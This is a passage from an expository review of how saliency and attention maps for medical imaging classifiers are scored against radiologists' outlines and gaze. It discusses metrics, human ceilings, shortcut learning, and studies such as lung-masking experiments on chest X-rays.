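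Occlusion misses evidence that appears more than once in the image. If a breast has two masses and either would be enough for a high score, covering one changes little, and both may look unimportant. Texture is an extreme case because every part of the breast can contain the same information. The model might rely on texture completely, yet covering any one square would not lower the score much.

SHAP, a method based on game theory, deals with this by hiding regions in many combinations. Imagine uncovering the regions of an image one by one in a random order. A region's SHAP value is the average change in the score at the moment when that region appears:

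value(region) = average over all orders of [score just after uncovering the region − score just before]

The values add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for a fully hidden one. Two masses that are each enough to produce the full score would share the credit equally, and a texture spread evenly over 100 regions would give each of them 1%. SHAP therefore preserves a signal spread over many regions in principle, but 100 regions have about 10³⁰ combinations, so software tries a small sample of them and the values contain random error. An error of one percentage point would barely affect a region worth 40%, but could double the value of a region worth 1% or reduce it to zero. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *AtMan* (2023) puts SHAP and a related method at several hundred thousand runs, too many for large language models.

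Both methods also feed the model images with blank areas, which were probably absent from its training data. Some of the change in the score may therefore come from the blank areas themselves.

### Scores for drawn regions

The simplest agreement score is the pointing game, also called the hit rate. The map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the annotated region:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

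The 41% that Pesapane and colleagues cite for Grad-CAM on mammograms is this score. It depends on only one point, and Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, were able to lower it from 100% to 0% without changing a model's accuracy.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the same measure of overlap as for the REFLACX radiologists' ellipses. To apply it to a map, researchers first choose a cut-off and keep only the part of the map above it:

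IoU = area in both / area in either

A closely related score, Dice, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark of seven models that link chest X-rays with text, reports all three scores.

IoU falls when a map is too large or too small, even if it is in the right place. A box six times the size of the annotated region cannot score above 1/6, however well it is centred. In Qiu's tests, the boxes drawn from CAM maps were typically about six times too large. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, calls IoU and Dice the wrong measures for attention maps because a model can use the right part of the anatomy without tracing the edge of the lesion. The pointing game avoids that problem, but a map can score a hit even when most of its heat is outside the annotated region.

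### Scores for gaze

A gaze record has no outline, so researchers need other scores. Correlation compares the model's map, P, with a gaze map, Q, pixel by pixel:

correlation = covariance(P, Q) / (standard deviation of P × standard deviation of Q)

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the separate fixations instead of a blurred gaze map. It measures how far the model's map exceeds its own average at the places where people looked, in standard deviations:

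NSS = average over fixations of (P at the fixation − mean of P) / standard deviation of P

Researchers also calculate an AUC, which here is the probability that the map is brighter at a randomly chosen fixation than at a randomly chosen point in the image.

People tend to look near the middle of an image, whatever it shows, so a map that is just a blob in the centre can score well without using the image. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) measured this effect on 300 ordinary photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. The table gives the scores of maps from people or from simple rules.

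| Map in Bylinskii and colleagues | Correlation | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Bits per fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| One viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Gaze map from another photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

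On AUC, the blob scored within 0.02 of a map of where a real person had looked. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by taking its comparison points from places where people fixated on other images, rather than from anywhere in the image. Most of those fixations are also near the centre, so the blob's score falls to 0.51, practically chance. The correction can go too far, because it also penalises a model for highlighting the centre when the important object is there.

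The last column treats the map as a set of probabilities, P, which add up to 1 over the image. The log-likelihood of the fixations is the average of log₂ P at the places where people looked, so it is high if the map gave those places a high probability. Subtracting the same average for a baseline map, B, here the central blob, gives the information gain in bits per fixation:

information gain = average over fixations of (log₂ P − log₂ B)

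One bit means that the map typically gave the fixated places twice as much probability as the baseline did. The estimate for unlimited viewers, 2.5 bits, means nearly six times as much. One viewer's map scored far below zero because it gave almost no probability to places where others looked, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Grad-CAM maps, which contain exact zeros, would have the same problem unless researchers first converted them to sensible probabilities.

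### The ceiling set by other people

People differ in where they look and what they outline, so researchers compare a model's score with a human ceiling rather than a perfect score. They estimate this ceiling by scoring one person's map against those of the others. A correlation of 0.38 is well below the maximum of 1, but it is 72% of what one viewer achieved on Bylinskii's photographs.

A model can score above the human ceiling. One person's two-second view contains only four to six fixations, so a smooth map of where people generally look can match the group better than an individual does. A high ceiling can also mislead. Lee and colleagues report that the smoothed maps of the two most similar radiologists had a similarity of 0.94, and that their model GazeX reached 0.89 with each of the two. Smoothing inflates both numbers, so a useful comparison also needs a floor, which is the score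 of a map that contains no information about the particular image.

### Three models on a 10 × 10 grid

In a hypothetical example, an image is divided into 100 cells, and a radiologist has outlined a lesion in five of them. Three models correctly call the image abnormal, and we have a perfectly faithful map for each.

Model A relies on the lesion. Its map divides the weight equally among five cells, four of them inside the outline and one next to it. The map and the outline share four cells and cover six in total, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67.

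Model B relies on a texture that is found all over the tissue and is more common in people with the disease. Each cell has about 1% of the weight, with slight random variation. The outline covers 5% of the image, so about 5% of the weight lies inside it, as expected by chance. The random variation determines which five cells are brightest, and there is a 77% probability that none of them is in the outline.

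Model C relies on a text marker that occupies five cells in a corner. None of its weight is inside the outline.

| Score | Model A (lesion) | Model B (texture) | Model C (marker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inside the outline | 80% | about 5% | 0% |
| Pointing game | hit, with a probability of 80% | hit, with a probability of about 5% | miss |
| IoU of the five brightest cells | 0.67 | most likely 0 | 0 |
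| Correlation with the outline | 0.79 | about 0 | −0.05 |

Every score ranks A first, which is right if the aim is to find the model that relies on the lesion. But B and C get nearly the same scores, although B would still work at another hospital and C might not. The small differences between their scores don't reflect this, because they arise only from B's evidence covering the whole image, including the lesion. A fourth model that relied on the overall sharpness of a particular scanner's images would have a map like B's and score the same.

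A score of this kind can expose a shortcut when all the legitimate evidence lies inside the region. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the square's colour revealed the digit, and another on images where the colours were random. Both networks classified more than 98% of the images correctly when the colour matched the digit, but the brightest point of the map lay on the digit in 4.8% of images for the network that had learned the colours, compared with 69.9% for the other. The evidence in these images clearly should come from the digit, whereas the tissue around a tumour may also contain real signs of disease.

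### Maps and radiologists' gaze

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 chest X-rays from REFLACX that all five radiologists had read. The team trained networks to recognise 14 labels, computed a Grad-CAM map for each label and averaged the 14 maps. They set a ceiling by comparing each radiologist's gaze map with the average of the other four, and used an evenly filled outline of the lungs and the space between them as the floor.

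The lung outline matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as one radiologist matched the other four, with correlations of 0.637 and 0.632. The best Grad-CAM map reached only 0.437. On this score, the outline would count as a perfect imitation of a radiologist, even though it contains no information about disease.

The team therefore subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays, adjusted to the position of the lungs:

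shuffled correlation = correlation(map, gaze on this X-ray) − correlation(map, average gaze)

The lung outline dropped to −0.187. The radiologists scored 0.028, and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues concluded that, after correction for the centre, a model's map can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is.

That claim is less impressive than it sounds, because the ceiling is barely above zero, the score of a random map. The gap was clearer on shuffled AUC, where the radiologists scored 0.558 and the model scored 0.529. The ranking of the networks also reversed depending on the score used. A version with "attention gates", which multiply parts of the feature maps to strengthen or suppress them, did worse than the plain version on ordinary correlation (0.343 against 0.437) but better on shuffled correlation (0.029 against −0.067).

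The normal X-rays explain part of the low ceiling. On these 17 images, the radiologists' shuffled correlation was −0.056, so each radiologist's gaze resembled the average map more than colleagues' gaze on the same image. On the 74 abnormal X-rays, it was 0.048. Radiologists seem to look at the same place when there is a finding and to follow a routine when there isn't. Averaging the maps for all 14 labels also matched gaze better than using only the maps for labels the model predicted to be present. The team suggests that this is because radiologists look for abnormalities that turn out to be absent.

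### Maps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison of maps with drawn regions. It tested seven ways of computing maps, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, on 668 chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark. The X-rays and outlines make up a dataset called CheXlocalize. The study scored maps only when the model had correctly detected the finding, so the model's misses did not lower the maps' scores.

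Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its IoU was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. Results were worst for small, elongated and irregular findings, as expected when a 14 × 14 grid is stretched to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. The model recognised medical devices such as tubes and wires very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90%.

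Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, and its IoU on consolidation was 56% higher. A coarse heat map is unlikely to be better than a radiologist at locating consolidation. Qiu later found that the three radiologists had drawn smaller outlines than the two who set the reference, typically covering about two thirds of the area. A large, blurry patch may have fitted the larger reference outlines better.

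The radiologists' own highest IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Saporta and colleagues recommend also reporting the hit rate, because two radiologists can mark the same finding but draw its border differently.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

In *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle asked whether transformers agree with radiologists better than convolutional networks do. They trained one model of each type on chest X-rays and on mammograms, and compared the maps with the regions radiologists drew. On chest X-rays, agreement was 94.7% for the transformer and 88.1% for the convolutional network. On mammograms, it was 97.0% and 94.9%. They concluded that the transformers' attention was not misplaced.

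These percentages are high because the team applied a cut-off to each map and then counted every pixel where it matched the annotation, including pixels that both left empty. On the 10 × 10 grid, Model A would score 98% and Model C, which relies on the text marker, would still score 90%. A blank map would score 95%.

Healthy images make this worse because they have no abnormality to outline, so a blank map would score 100% on them. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test were healthy. The transformer may have scored higher on agreement only because its maps had fewer pixels above the cut-off.

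The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network type either. The maps came from attention rollout for the transformer and from occlusion for the convolutional network. The transformer had also been trained on medical images before it was trained to make the diagnoses, while the convolutional network used fixed filters learned from everyday photographs.

### Moving the box elsewhere

Qiu's benchmark includes a baseline, which comparisons with outlines usually lack. For each finding, it draws a box around the brightest part of the map and compares it with boxes of the same size that are shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre of the image. If a moved box overlaps the radiologist's box just as often, the map has contributed nothing beyond the size of the box.

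On ChestX-ray14, a public collection with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, Qiu counted a success when the IoU was at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. With one common network, CAM succeeded for 48% of boxes and Grad-CAM for 53%, averaged over eight findings. The best moved boxes succeeded for 37% and 36%, so most of each score could be achieved without knowing where the disease was. The heart is always in about the same place, so for an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position succeeded every time under a similar criterion. Across three networks and both criteria, CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings.

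The test is hard but not impossible. Qiu scored the outlines by the three CheXlocalize radiologists as if a model had produced them. The outlines beat the moved boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings, depending on how they were scored. On the same collection, the two kinds of map beat the moved boxes on two or three.

The scores also depended on settings that papers seldom report. Qiu first drew each box around the area above 50% of the map's range. Under the lenient criterion, raising the cut-off for CAM to 70% increased its success rate over all the boxes from 53% to 59%, which is more than the four-point gap between CAM and Grad-CAM at the original cut-off. But it halved CAM's rate, from 14% to 7%, when success required an IoU of at least 0.5.

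Qiu also made a map that contained no information about the classifier. A separate network, trained without diagnoses, compared each patch of an X-ray with the same place on 1,000 other X-rays and highlighted patches that looked unusual. This map succeeded for 50% of boxes, about as often as CAM. A map can therefore explain nothing about the model and still match radiologists as well as a standard attribution map does.

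Multiplying the two maps together raised the success rate over all the boxes to 64%, compared with 53% for CAM and 57% for Grad-CAM, although the advantage disappeared under other rules for drawing the box. Qiu then used occlusion to check which areas affected the classifier's score. The combined map, which had agreed best with the radiologists, was the least faithful to the model. Its rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.15, compared with 0.22 for CAM and 0.20 for Grad-CAM.

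## Whether agreement with experts shows acceptable reasoning

A hospital must make three assumptions to conclude from a high agreement score that a model reaches its answers in an acceptable way.

1. The map is faithful, so it shows what the model relied on.
2. The expert's region contains valid evidence of the disease.
3. No valid evidence lies outside the region.

If all three are true, the model used valid evidence when its map matches the region and something else, such as a shortcut, when the map falls elsewhere.

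*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies every area with a substantial influence on the output, and no other area. A good match with an expert's outline can be trusted only if the map shows every influential area. Otherwise, it could highlight only the tumour while the model also relies on a text marker in the corner. A poor match is a reason for distrust only if the map leaves out areas without substantial influence, because a bright patch outside the outline may otherwise have had no effect on the output.

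Judging a model's reasoning by its agreement with experts assumes that attention maps show what the model uses, and that the region experts outline contains valid evidence. In some experiments, the maps did not track what changes a model's output, which undermines the first assumption. Disagreement between radiologists and shortcuts that lie inside the outline cast doubt on the second.

Research on gist, the impression radiologists form from a brief glimpse of an image, challenges the assumption that no valid evidence lies outside the regions experts mark. In the half-second experiments, which did not use eye tracking, radiologists responded to signs of abnormality in breasts that had no lesion to outline. A model that relied on the same signs would be counted as disagreeing with the experts. Such a mismatch doesn't show that a particular model's reasoning is acceptable, since a shortcut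 can produce one too.

### The case for requiring agreement

Checking a model's agreement with experts can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. To find one by measuring accuracy, researchers have to guess what it might be and collect images in which it no longer predicts the label. They can compute an agreement score with only the ordinary test images and a set of expert outlines.

Bang and colleagues propose averaging agreement scores over a whole dataset and reporting them beside accuracy. In their demonstration, they trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where nearly all the black-haired people were smiling and nearly all the blond people were not. It classified 93.6% of similarly biased test images correctly, but only 66.2% when hair colour and smiling were unrelated. The agreement score provided a warning sign without the second set of images. The brightest point of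 the network's map never fell on the mouth, while for a network trained on balanced images it did so 26.3% of the time.

Agreement also gives a doctor something to check. If a map highlights a lump, the radiologist can magnify it, compare it with an older mammogram or order an ultrasound scan. If the model has responded to texture throughout the breast, looking again will probably not settle whether it was right. *Evaluating Explainability*, by US Food and Drug Administration researchers, likewise values explanations because doctors can compare the AI's reasoning with their own judgement. Its framework tests plausibility before faithfulness, on the grounds that an implausible explanation may offer little insight even if it reflects the model's workings. The framework requires both but sets no pass mark for either.

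The framework would also extend the reference beyond the lesion to nearby structures that radiologists consult, which eye tracking could help identify. Valid evidence would then be less likely to lie outside the reference. But if the evidence is spread through the whole breast, the reference would have to cover the whole breast, and almost any map would match it.

For some tasks, the location is part of the answer. A doctor taking a biopsy has to put the needle into the lump, and a sample from healthy tissue could wrongly reassure the patient. A model that correctly detects cancer but marks the wrong place can't guide the biopsy, however good its reasons. Comparing the mark with an expert's outline of the lump is a fair test for this task, whether or not the mark explains how the model reached its score.

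A hospital could also defend the standard as a precaution. If it rejects a sound model, it loses some accuracy, but if it accepts a model that relies on a shortcut, that model might fail badly on new patients. The precaution is justified if shortcuts are common enough to outweigh the loss of some good models, even if not every mismatch reflects a shortcut. This policy is reasonable for a model that detects lung nodules, but harder to defend for one that predicts cancer years ahead, when there may be no lesion for experts to look at.

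Experiments by Bang and colleagues also show how the standard can wrongly flag a network. They trained three networks on balanced images of faces, and all three recognised smiles with 92% or 93% accuracy. The brightest point of the map fell on the mouth 84% of the time for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third. The third network's brightest point fell on the nose in 54% of images and almost never on the hair. The area around the nose changes shape when someone smiles, so it can contain real evidence. Yet judged by the mouth alone, this network looks about as bad as the one that had learned hair colour.

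The team then compared 195 networks that classify everyday photographs. Some accurate networks had low agreement scores, and some with high agreement were inaccurate. Agreement did not predict how well a network adapted to a new set of images from one example per category. This counts against the standard, since a network that uses the right evidence should cope better with new images. But the new images were small and simple, so a harder test might produce a different result.

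### Good matches from unfaithful maps

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They used occlusion to measure how much each of 256 patches of an X-ray affected the model's preference for its answer. For MedGemma, a medical model, the brightest point on maps that combined attention weights with gradients fell inside the radiologists' outlines in as many as 51% of cases. On another collection of X-rays, the same kind of map tended to rank patches in the opposite order to their measured effect, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.26. Someone who judged the maps by the outlines could easily have accepted them as explanations of the model's answers.

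These negative correlations are weak and may not hold generally. On a third collection, the correlation for plain attention weights was slightly positive (about 0.06). Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in many patches. Still, none of the results suggests that the maps reliably showed what the model used.

Making a model's attention map match experts' more closely does not necessarily make the map more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour on MRI. One version also learned to produce corresponding maps for an image and a flipped or cropped copy of it. In that version, the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour 36% of the time instead of 27%, and the share of the map's heat inside the tumour rose from 11%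 to 18%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

For pituitary tumours, both versions were about 94% to 95% accurate, but the brightest point fell inside the tumour only 7% and 13% of the time. This mismatch may be a real warning. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from cues such as which slice of the scan someone selected.

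Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain how a good match can hide the real reason for a decision. They discuss systems in which one component selects a few words from a text and another makes a decision from those words alone. In their hypothetical example, a reviewer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its short length. The selecting component has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews and to highlight the kinds of words that people give as reasons. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the system calls the review negative. A person would have chosen the same word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the system's decision.

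Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that developers should not make plausibility a goal. A person may explain a decision to persuade someone that it was right, but the user of an AI system wants to understand how it reached the decision, including when it is wrong. An explanation designed to be convincing works against that user, so Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

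### When a convincing map misleads a doctor

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanations. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The 2025 version of their paper defines it as a similarity:

plausibility = similarity(human explanation, AI explanation)

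This definition of plausibility doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its answer is right, yet plausibility is a popular test. Jin and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues in which 62 of the 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new explanation method used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria.

They illustrate the danger with a model that is right 90% of the time. A hospital chooses the explanation method with the most plausible maps, and doctors therefore accept the model's suggestion in an extra 5% of cases. Jin and colleagues assume that maps are just as plausible when the model is wrong, so 10% of these extra acceptances are errors:

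10% × 5% = 0.5%

In 0.5% of cases, then, a convincing map has led a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of accepting more suggestions. Among 1,000 cases, doctors accept 50 more suggestions, of which 45 are right and 5 are wrong. Whether patients are better off depends on how often the doctors would have been right by themselves. Doctors who are right 80% of the time would have made 10 errors in those 50 cases, so accepting the suggestions prevents 5 errors overall. Doctors who are right 95% of the time would have made 2 or 3, so they do worse by accepting the suggestions.

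Jin and colleagues acknowledge that less accurate doctors can gain in this way. Their objection is that the team can never beat the better of its two members. Suppose that doctors are right with probability h and the model with probability m, and that doctors accept a share a of its suggestions regardless of who is right:

team accuracy = a × m + (1 − a) × h

The result always lies between h and m. If the model is better than the doctors, the hospital could do at least as well by following the model without any explanations. To beat both, doctors have to accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues derive a condition for this, under which doctors with 80% accuracy who accept half of this model's wrong suggestions would have to accept more than about 78% of its right ones.

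The argument therefore depends on whether maps are more plausible when the model is right. Jin and colleagues say that the definition of plausibility does not involve correctness, but the two could still be correlated in practice. If a model mistakes a crossing of ribs for a nodule, a faithful map will highlight the ribs, and the radiologist may spot the error.

Data from one study of brain tumour grading do not settle whether agreement with experts shows acceptable reasoning. The study applied 16 heat-map methods to five networks, and the methods with more plausible maps also produced more misleading ones, with a correlation of 0.84. It counted a map as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the network's probability for the correct answer by more than 0.75. Those probabilities were the same for all 16 methods, so any method that put more heat in the tumours would tend to produce more maps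 counted as misleading. Comparing the plausibility of maps for right and wrong answers would have been a better test.

The example also assumes that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept a suggestion. Jin and colleagues tested this with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who graded tumours on 25 brain scans before and after seeing a model's grade and heat map. The surgeons rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map matched their own judgement. Ratings averaged 6.5 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it did not. After adjusting for scan difficulty, the team estimated that a plausible map raised agreement from 77% to 94%. The true effect could be smaller, because surgeons who had already reached the same grade as the model may have rated its map more generously.

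Jin and colleagues allow developers to pursue plausibility in one case, when the model itself learns the features that experts use, so that its maps improve because its predictions do. Choosing a map method because its maps look plausible does not qualify, since it changes the maps but not the model. The exception permits training a model on experts' knowledge, provided that the maps do not improve faster than the predictions. But it assumes that the model should use the experts' features, and a model that uses lesion-free tissue would not benefit from it.

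### Training one network to match and to miss

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how far an agreement score can move while accuracy stays much the same. They started with a network that recognises findings on chest X-rays and trained it further on 668 images from CheXlocalize. The training minimised the sum of two errors:

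total error = classification error + squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the target

The target was the area inside the radiologists' outline in one version and everything outside it in the other. The team then tested the networks on other images from the same collection.

| Network in Baniecki and colleagues | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Widened centre of the chest, AUC | Widened centre of the chest, hit rate |
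|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.84 | 11% | 0.83 | 36% |
| Trained to place its map inside | 0.84 | 58% | 0.87 | 93% |
| Trained to place its map outside | 0.83 | 3% | 0.87 | 0% |

For a widened centre of the chest, one network's maps hit the outline almost every time and the other's never did, yet the two networks recognised the finding equally well. The training may have changed the maps without much changing what the networks relied on. In that case, at least one set of maps is unfaithful, and even a 93% hit rate is poor evidence of good reasoning. Or the training may have changed both. The second network must then have found enough evidence outside the outline to reach an AUC of 0.87, so a poor match doesn't mean that a network lacks useful evidence.

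But that evidence may not be valid, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and a shortcut could have worked on both. So the experiment doesn't show that a mismatch is harmless. It does show that developers can train a network to pass or fail a test of agreement, and that its accuracy on images like those it was trained on may not reveal which.

The result also varies more than the table shows. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with three types of network and four other map methods, with and without prior training on medical images. The version trained to place its map inside the outlines had the higher AUC in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Some differences were negligible, such as 0.724 against 0.723, while others were large, such as 0.793 against 0.680. If the training really changed which parts of the image these networks relied on, the evidence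 outside the outlines was often weaker. The team trained each network only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

The same ambiguity affects the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, who attributed the poor match with radiologists' outlines to the map methods. Baniecki and colleagues point out that the network may have caused it instead.

### Right places and wrong reasons

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the evidence is, not how the model used it. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that focuses on an apple but recognises it only by its red colour, so it would fail on a green one. In radiology, a chest drain ends in the space around the lung, which is also where a radiologist would outline the trapped air of a collapsed lung. A model that had learned to recognise drains could therefore produce a map that falls inside the outline and counts as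 a hit.

Conversely, a model may use sound evidence from a place that the expert did not mark. One model may use the edges of the rib cage to judge whether a heart is enlarged, as radiologists do. Another may use the texture of tissue without a lesion to estimate the risk of breast cancer. Both models would score poorly on agreement with experts, while the model that had learned to recognise drains would pass.

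These cases differ in how the evidence relates to the disease. A drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, whereas a texture present before the tumour could help identify a woman at risk, even though nobody can draw its outline.

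## Testing a model that relies on areas outside the annotated region

A model's map may be brightest outside the region an expert outlined for four main reasons. The model may be using a shortcut, such as a text marker in the corner of the image. It may be using legitimate context next to the finding, as radiologists do when they compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest. It may have learned a diffuse sign of disease, like the signal some risk models seem to find in mammograms with no visible lesion. Or the map may be unfaithful, and the model actually relies on the outlined region.

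The map alone can't show which explanation is right. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, compared a transformer with a convolutional network on breast ultrasound images. The convolutional network's highest-scoring areas tended to fall on the lesion, while the transformer's were often in the background, even though it classified the images reliably. The team concluded that transformers trained in the usual way rely on background shortcuts. But their map measures how similar each patch's numbers are to those of the class token, not how much the patch affects the diagnosis, and a background patch's numbers may include information from the lesion. If covering the lesion sharply reduced the transformer's accuracy, the map would be misleading and the model might not be using a shortcut.

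Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing the images and measuring how the model's accuracy changes. The table lists the result expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Cover the annotated region | Cover everything else | Test at another hospital | Balance or remove the suspected cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Small fall | Large fall | Usually a large fall | Large fall |
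| Legitimate context | Partial fall | Fall, with recovery once a margin around the region is visible | Little change | Little change |
| Diffuse sign of disease | Small fall | Gradual fall as more is covered | Little change | Little change |
| Unfaithful map | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Each prediction has exceptions. Accuracy may fall on partly covered images simply because they differ from the images the model was trained on. A model that relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain can remain accurate at another hospital, because doctors there use drains too. Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital when the model relies on a real but diffuse sign, if that sign consists of fine texture that another manufacturer's machine smooths away.

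### Removing the lungs from chest X-rays

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested how well networks can diagnose chest X-rays without the part that matters most. They used 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Outlines of the lungs came from existing software. The team made five versions of each image:

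1. the full image
2. the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
3. the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
4. only the lungs, cut out along their outline
5. only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five. When networks were tested on the same version they were trained on, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 for every version. Even networks that had never seen anything inside the rectangle reached at least 0.85. The lowest AUC these networks had for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia.

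Some of this performance could come from recognizing the type of patient. To measure that, the team trained a simple statistical model without images, using only each patient's year of birth, sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. The beam usually enters from the front when a patient is too ill to stand. This model reached 0.72 for effusion, 0.77 for an enlarged heart and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks given images without lungs did better, so they must have used other information in the rest of the image. That information needn't have been a sign of disease, because an X-ray also contains information about the patient's build, the machine, and any tubes or wires.

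The networks trained on full images are closer to what a hospital would use. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks scored near or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. Their performance approached its normal level only when the team widened the cut-out considerably.

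A radiology resident with five years' experience then looked for the same conditions in 75 of the test images, 15 of each version. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of these conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. The resident also struggled with the full images, partly because the team had withheld the direction of the beam, which affects how large the heart looks.

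The same method gave a very different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 photographs of the retina, the AUC was 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. It fell to 0.58 when the disc was blacked out along its outline and to 0.44 when a rectangle containing it was blacked out, as one would expect from a network that relies on the disc.

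But the network could still have been using the disc for the wrong reason. To test whether the size of the cut-out affected the result, the team enlarged it in only one of the two groups of images, healthy or glaucoma. The AUC of the disc-only network reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Doctors look at the proportions of structures within the disc, and the disc's size is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A map centred on the disc would have looked reasonable even if the network was relying on size.

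### Whether the lung experiment proves a shortcut

Sourget and colleagues interpret the chest X-ray results as evidence of shortcuts, but they caution that their method measures only the risk of a shortcut and that further analysis is needed to tell whether one is present. Some evidence outside the lung outline is legitimate.

Effusion is the clearest example because the fluid collects around the lung, especially in the narrow recesses at its base. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used outlines from the same software and found that even a shape drawn around both lungs and the heart would cut across these recesses, so they had to extend it downwards. Blacking out the lungs along their outline can therefore leave some of the fluid and the whole heart in view. The rectangle hides the heart and much more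 of the fluid, so the AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion in those images is harder to explain by fluid or heart left in view.

The black shapes also contain information. Fluid can change the apparent shape of a lung, and a large heart takes up space that the left lung would otherwise fill. A network could detect both from the edge of the blacked-out area alone. Even a rectangle reveals the height and width of the lungs. The glaucoma result shows that networks respond to the size of a cut-out. Training a network on only the black shapes would show how much information they contain.

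An image can also contain information that a model doesn't use. A network trained on images without lungs has to learn from what remains, which an ordinary network might ignore. The results from networks trained on full images are more relevant here, but cutting out the lungs removes far more of the picture than blacking them out, and may simply confuse the network more.

SHAP maps gave more specific evidence of a shortcut. In some X-rays, a pacemaker raised the network's score for an enlarged heart, though the heart also contributed. In others, the maps highlighted the edge of the image for no reason the team could see. The team adds that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss a cue such as the noise of a particular scanner.

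The experiment is good evidence that PadChest images contain a lot of predictive information outside the lungs, and reasonable evidence that ordinary networks use some of it. It remains unclear how much of that information is a shortcut.

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, tested the alternative that networks need legitimate context. They trained networks on NIH X-rays, either in full or with everything outside the lungs removed. A tight cut-out lowered performance on five abnormalities. A looser one, which kept the outline of the heart and the area where vessels enter the lungs, partly restored it. This is what we would expect if the networks need legitimate context, but a wider margin could also bring back tubes and wires. They also split the data by image, not by patient, so X-rays from some of the test patients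 may have been in the training data.

### Testing at another hospital

Shortcuts often depend on one hospital's practices, so Sourget and colleagues also tested their networks on 22,004 NIH images. For effusion, networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.72. Those trained without lungs had 0.63 when the team had blacked out the lungs' outline and 0.58 when it had blacked out a rectangle. For the other conditions, the networks trained without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55.

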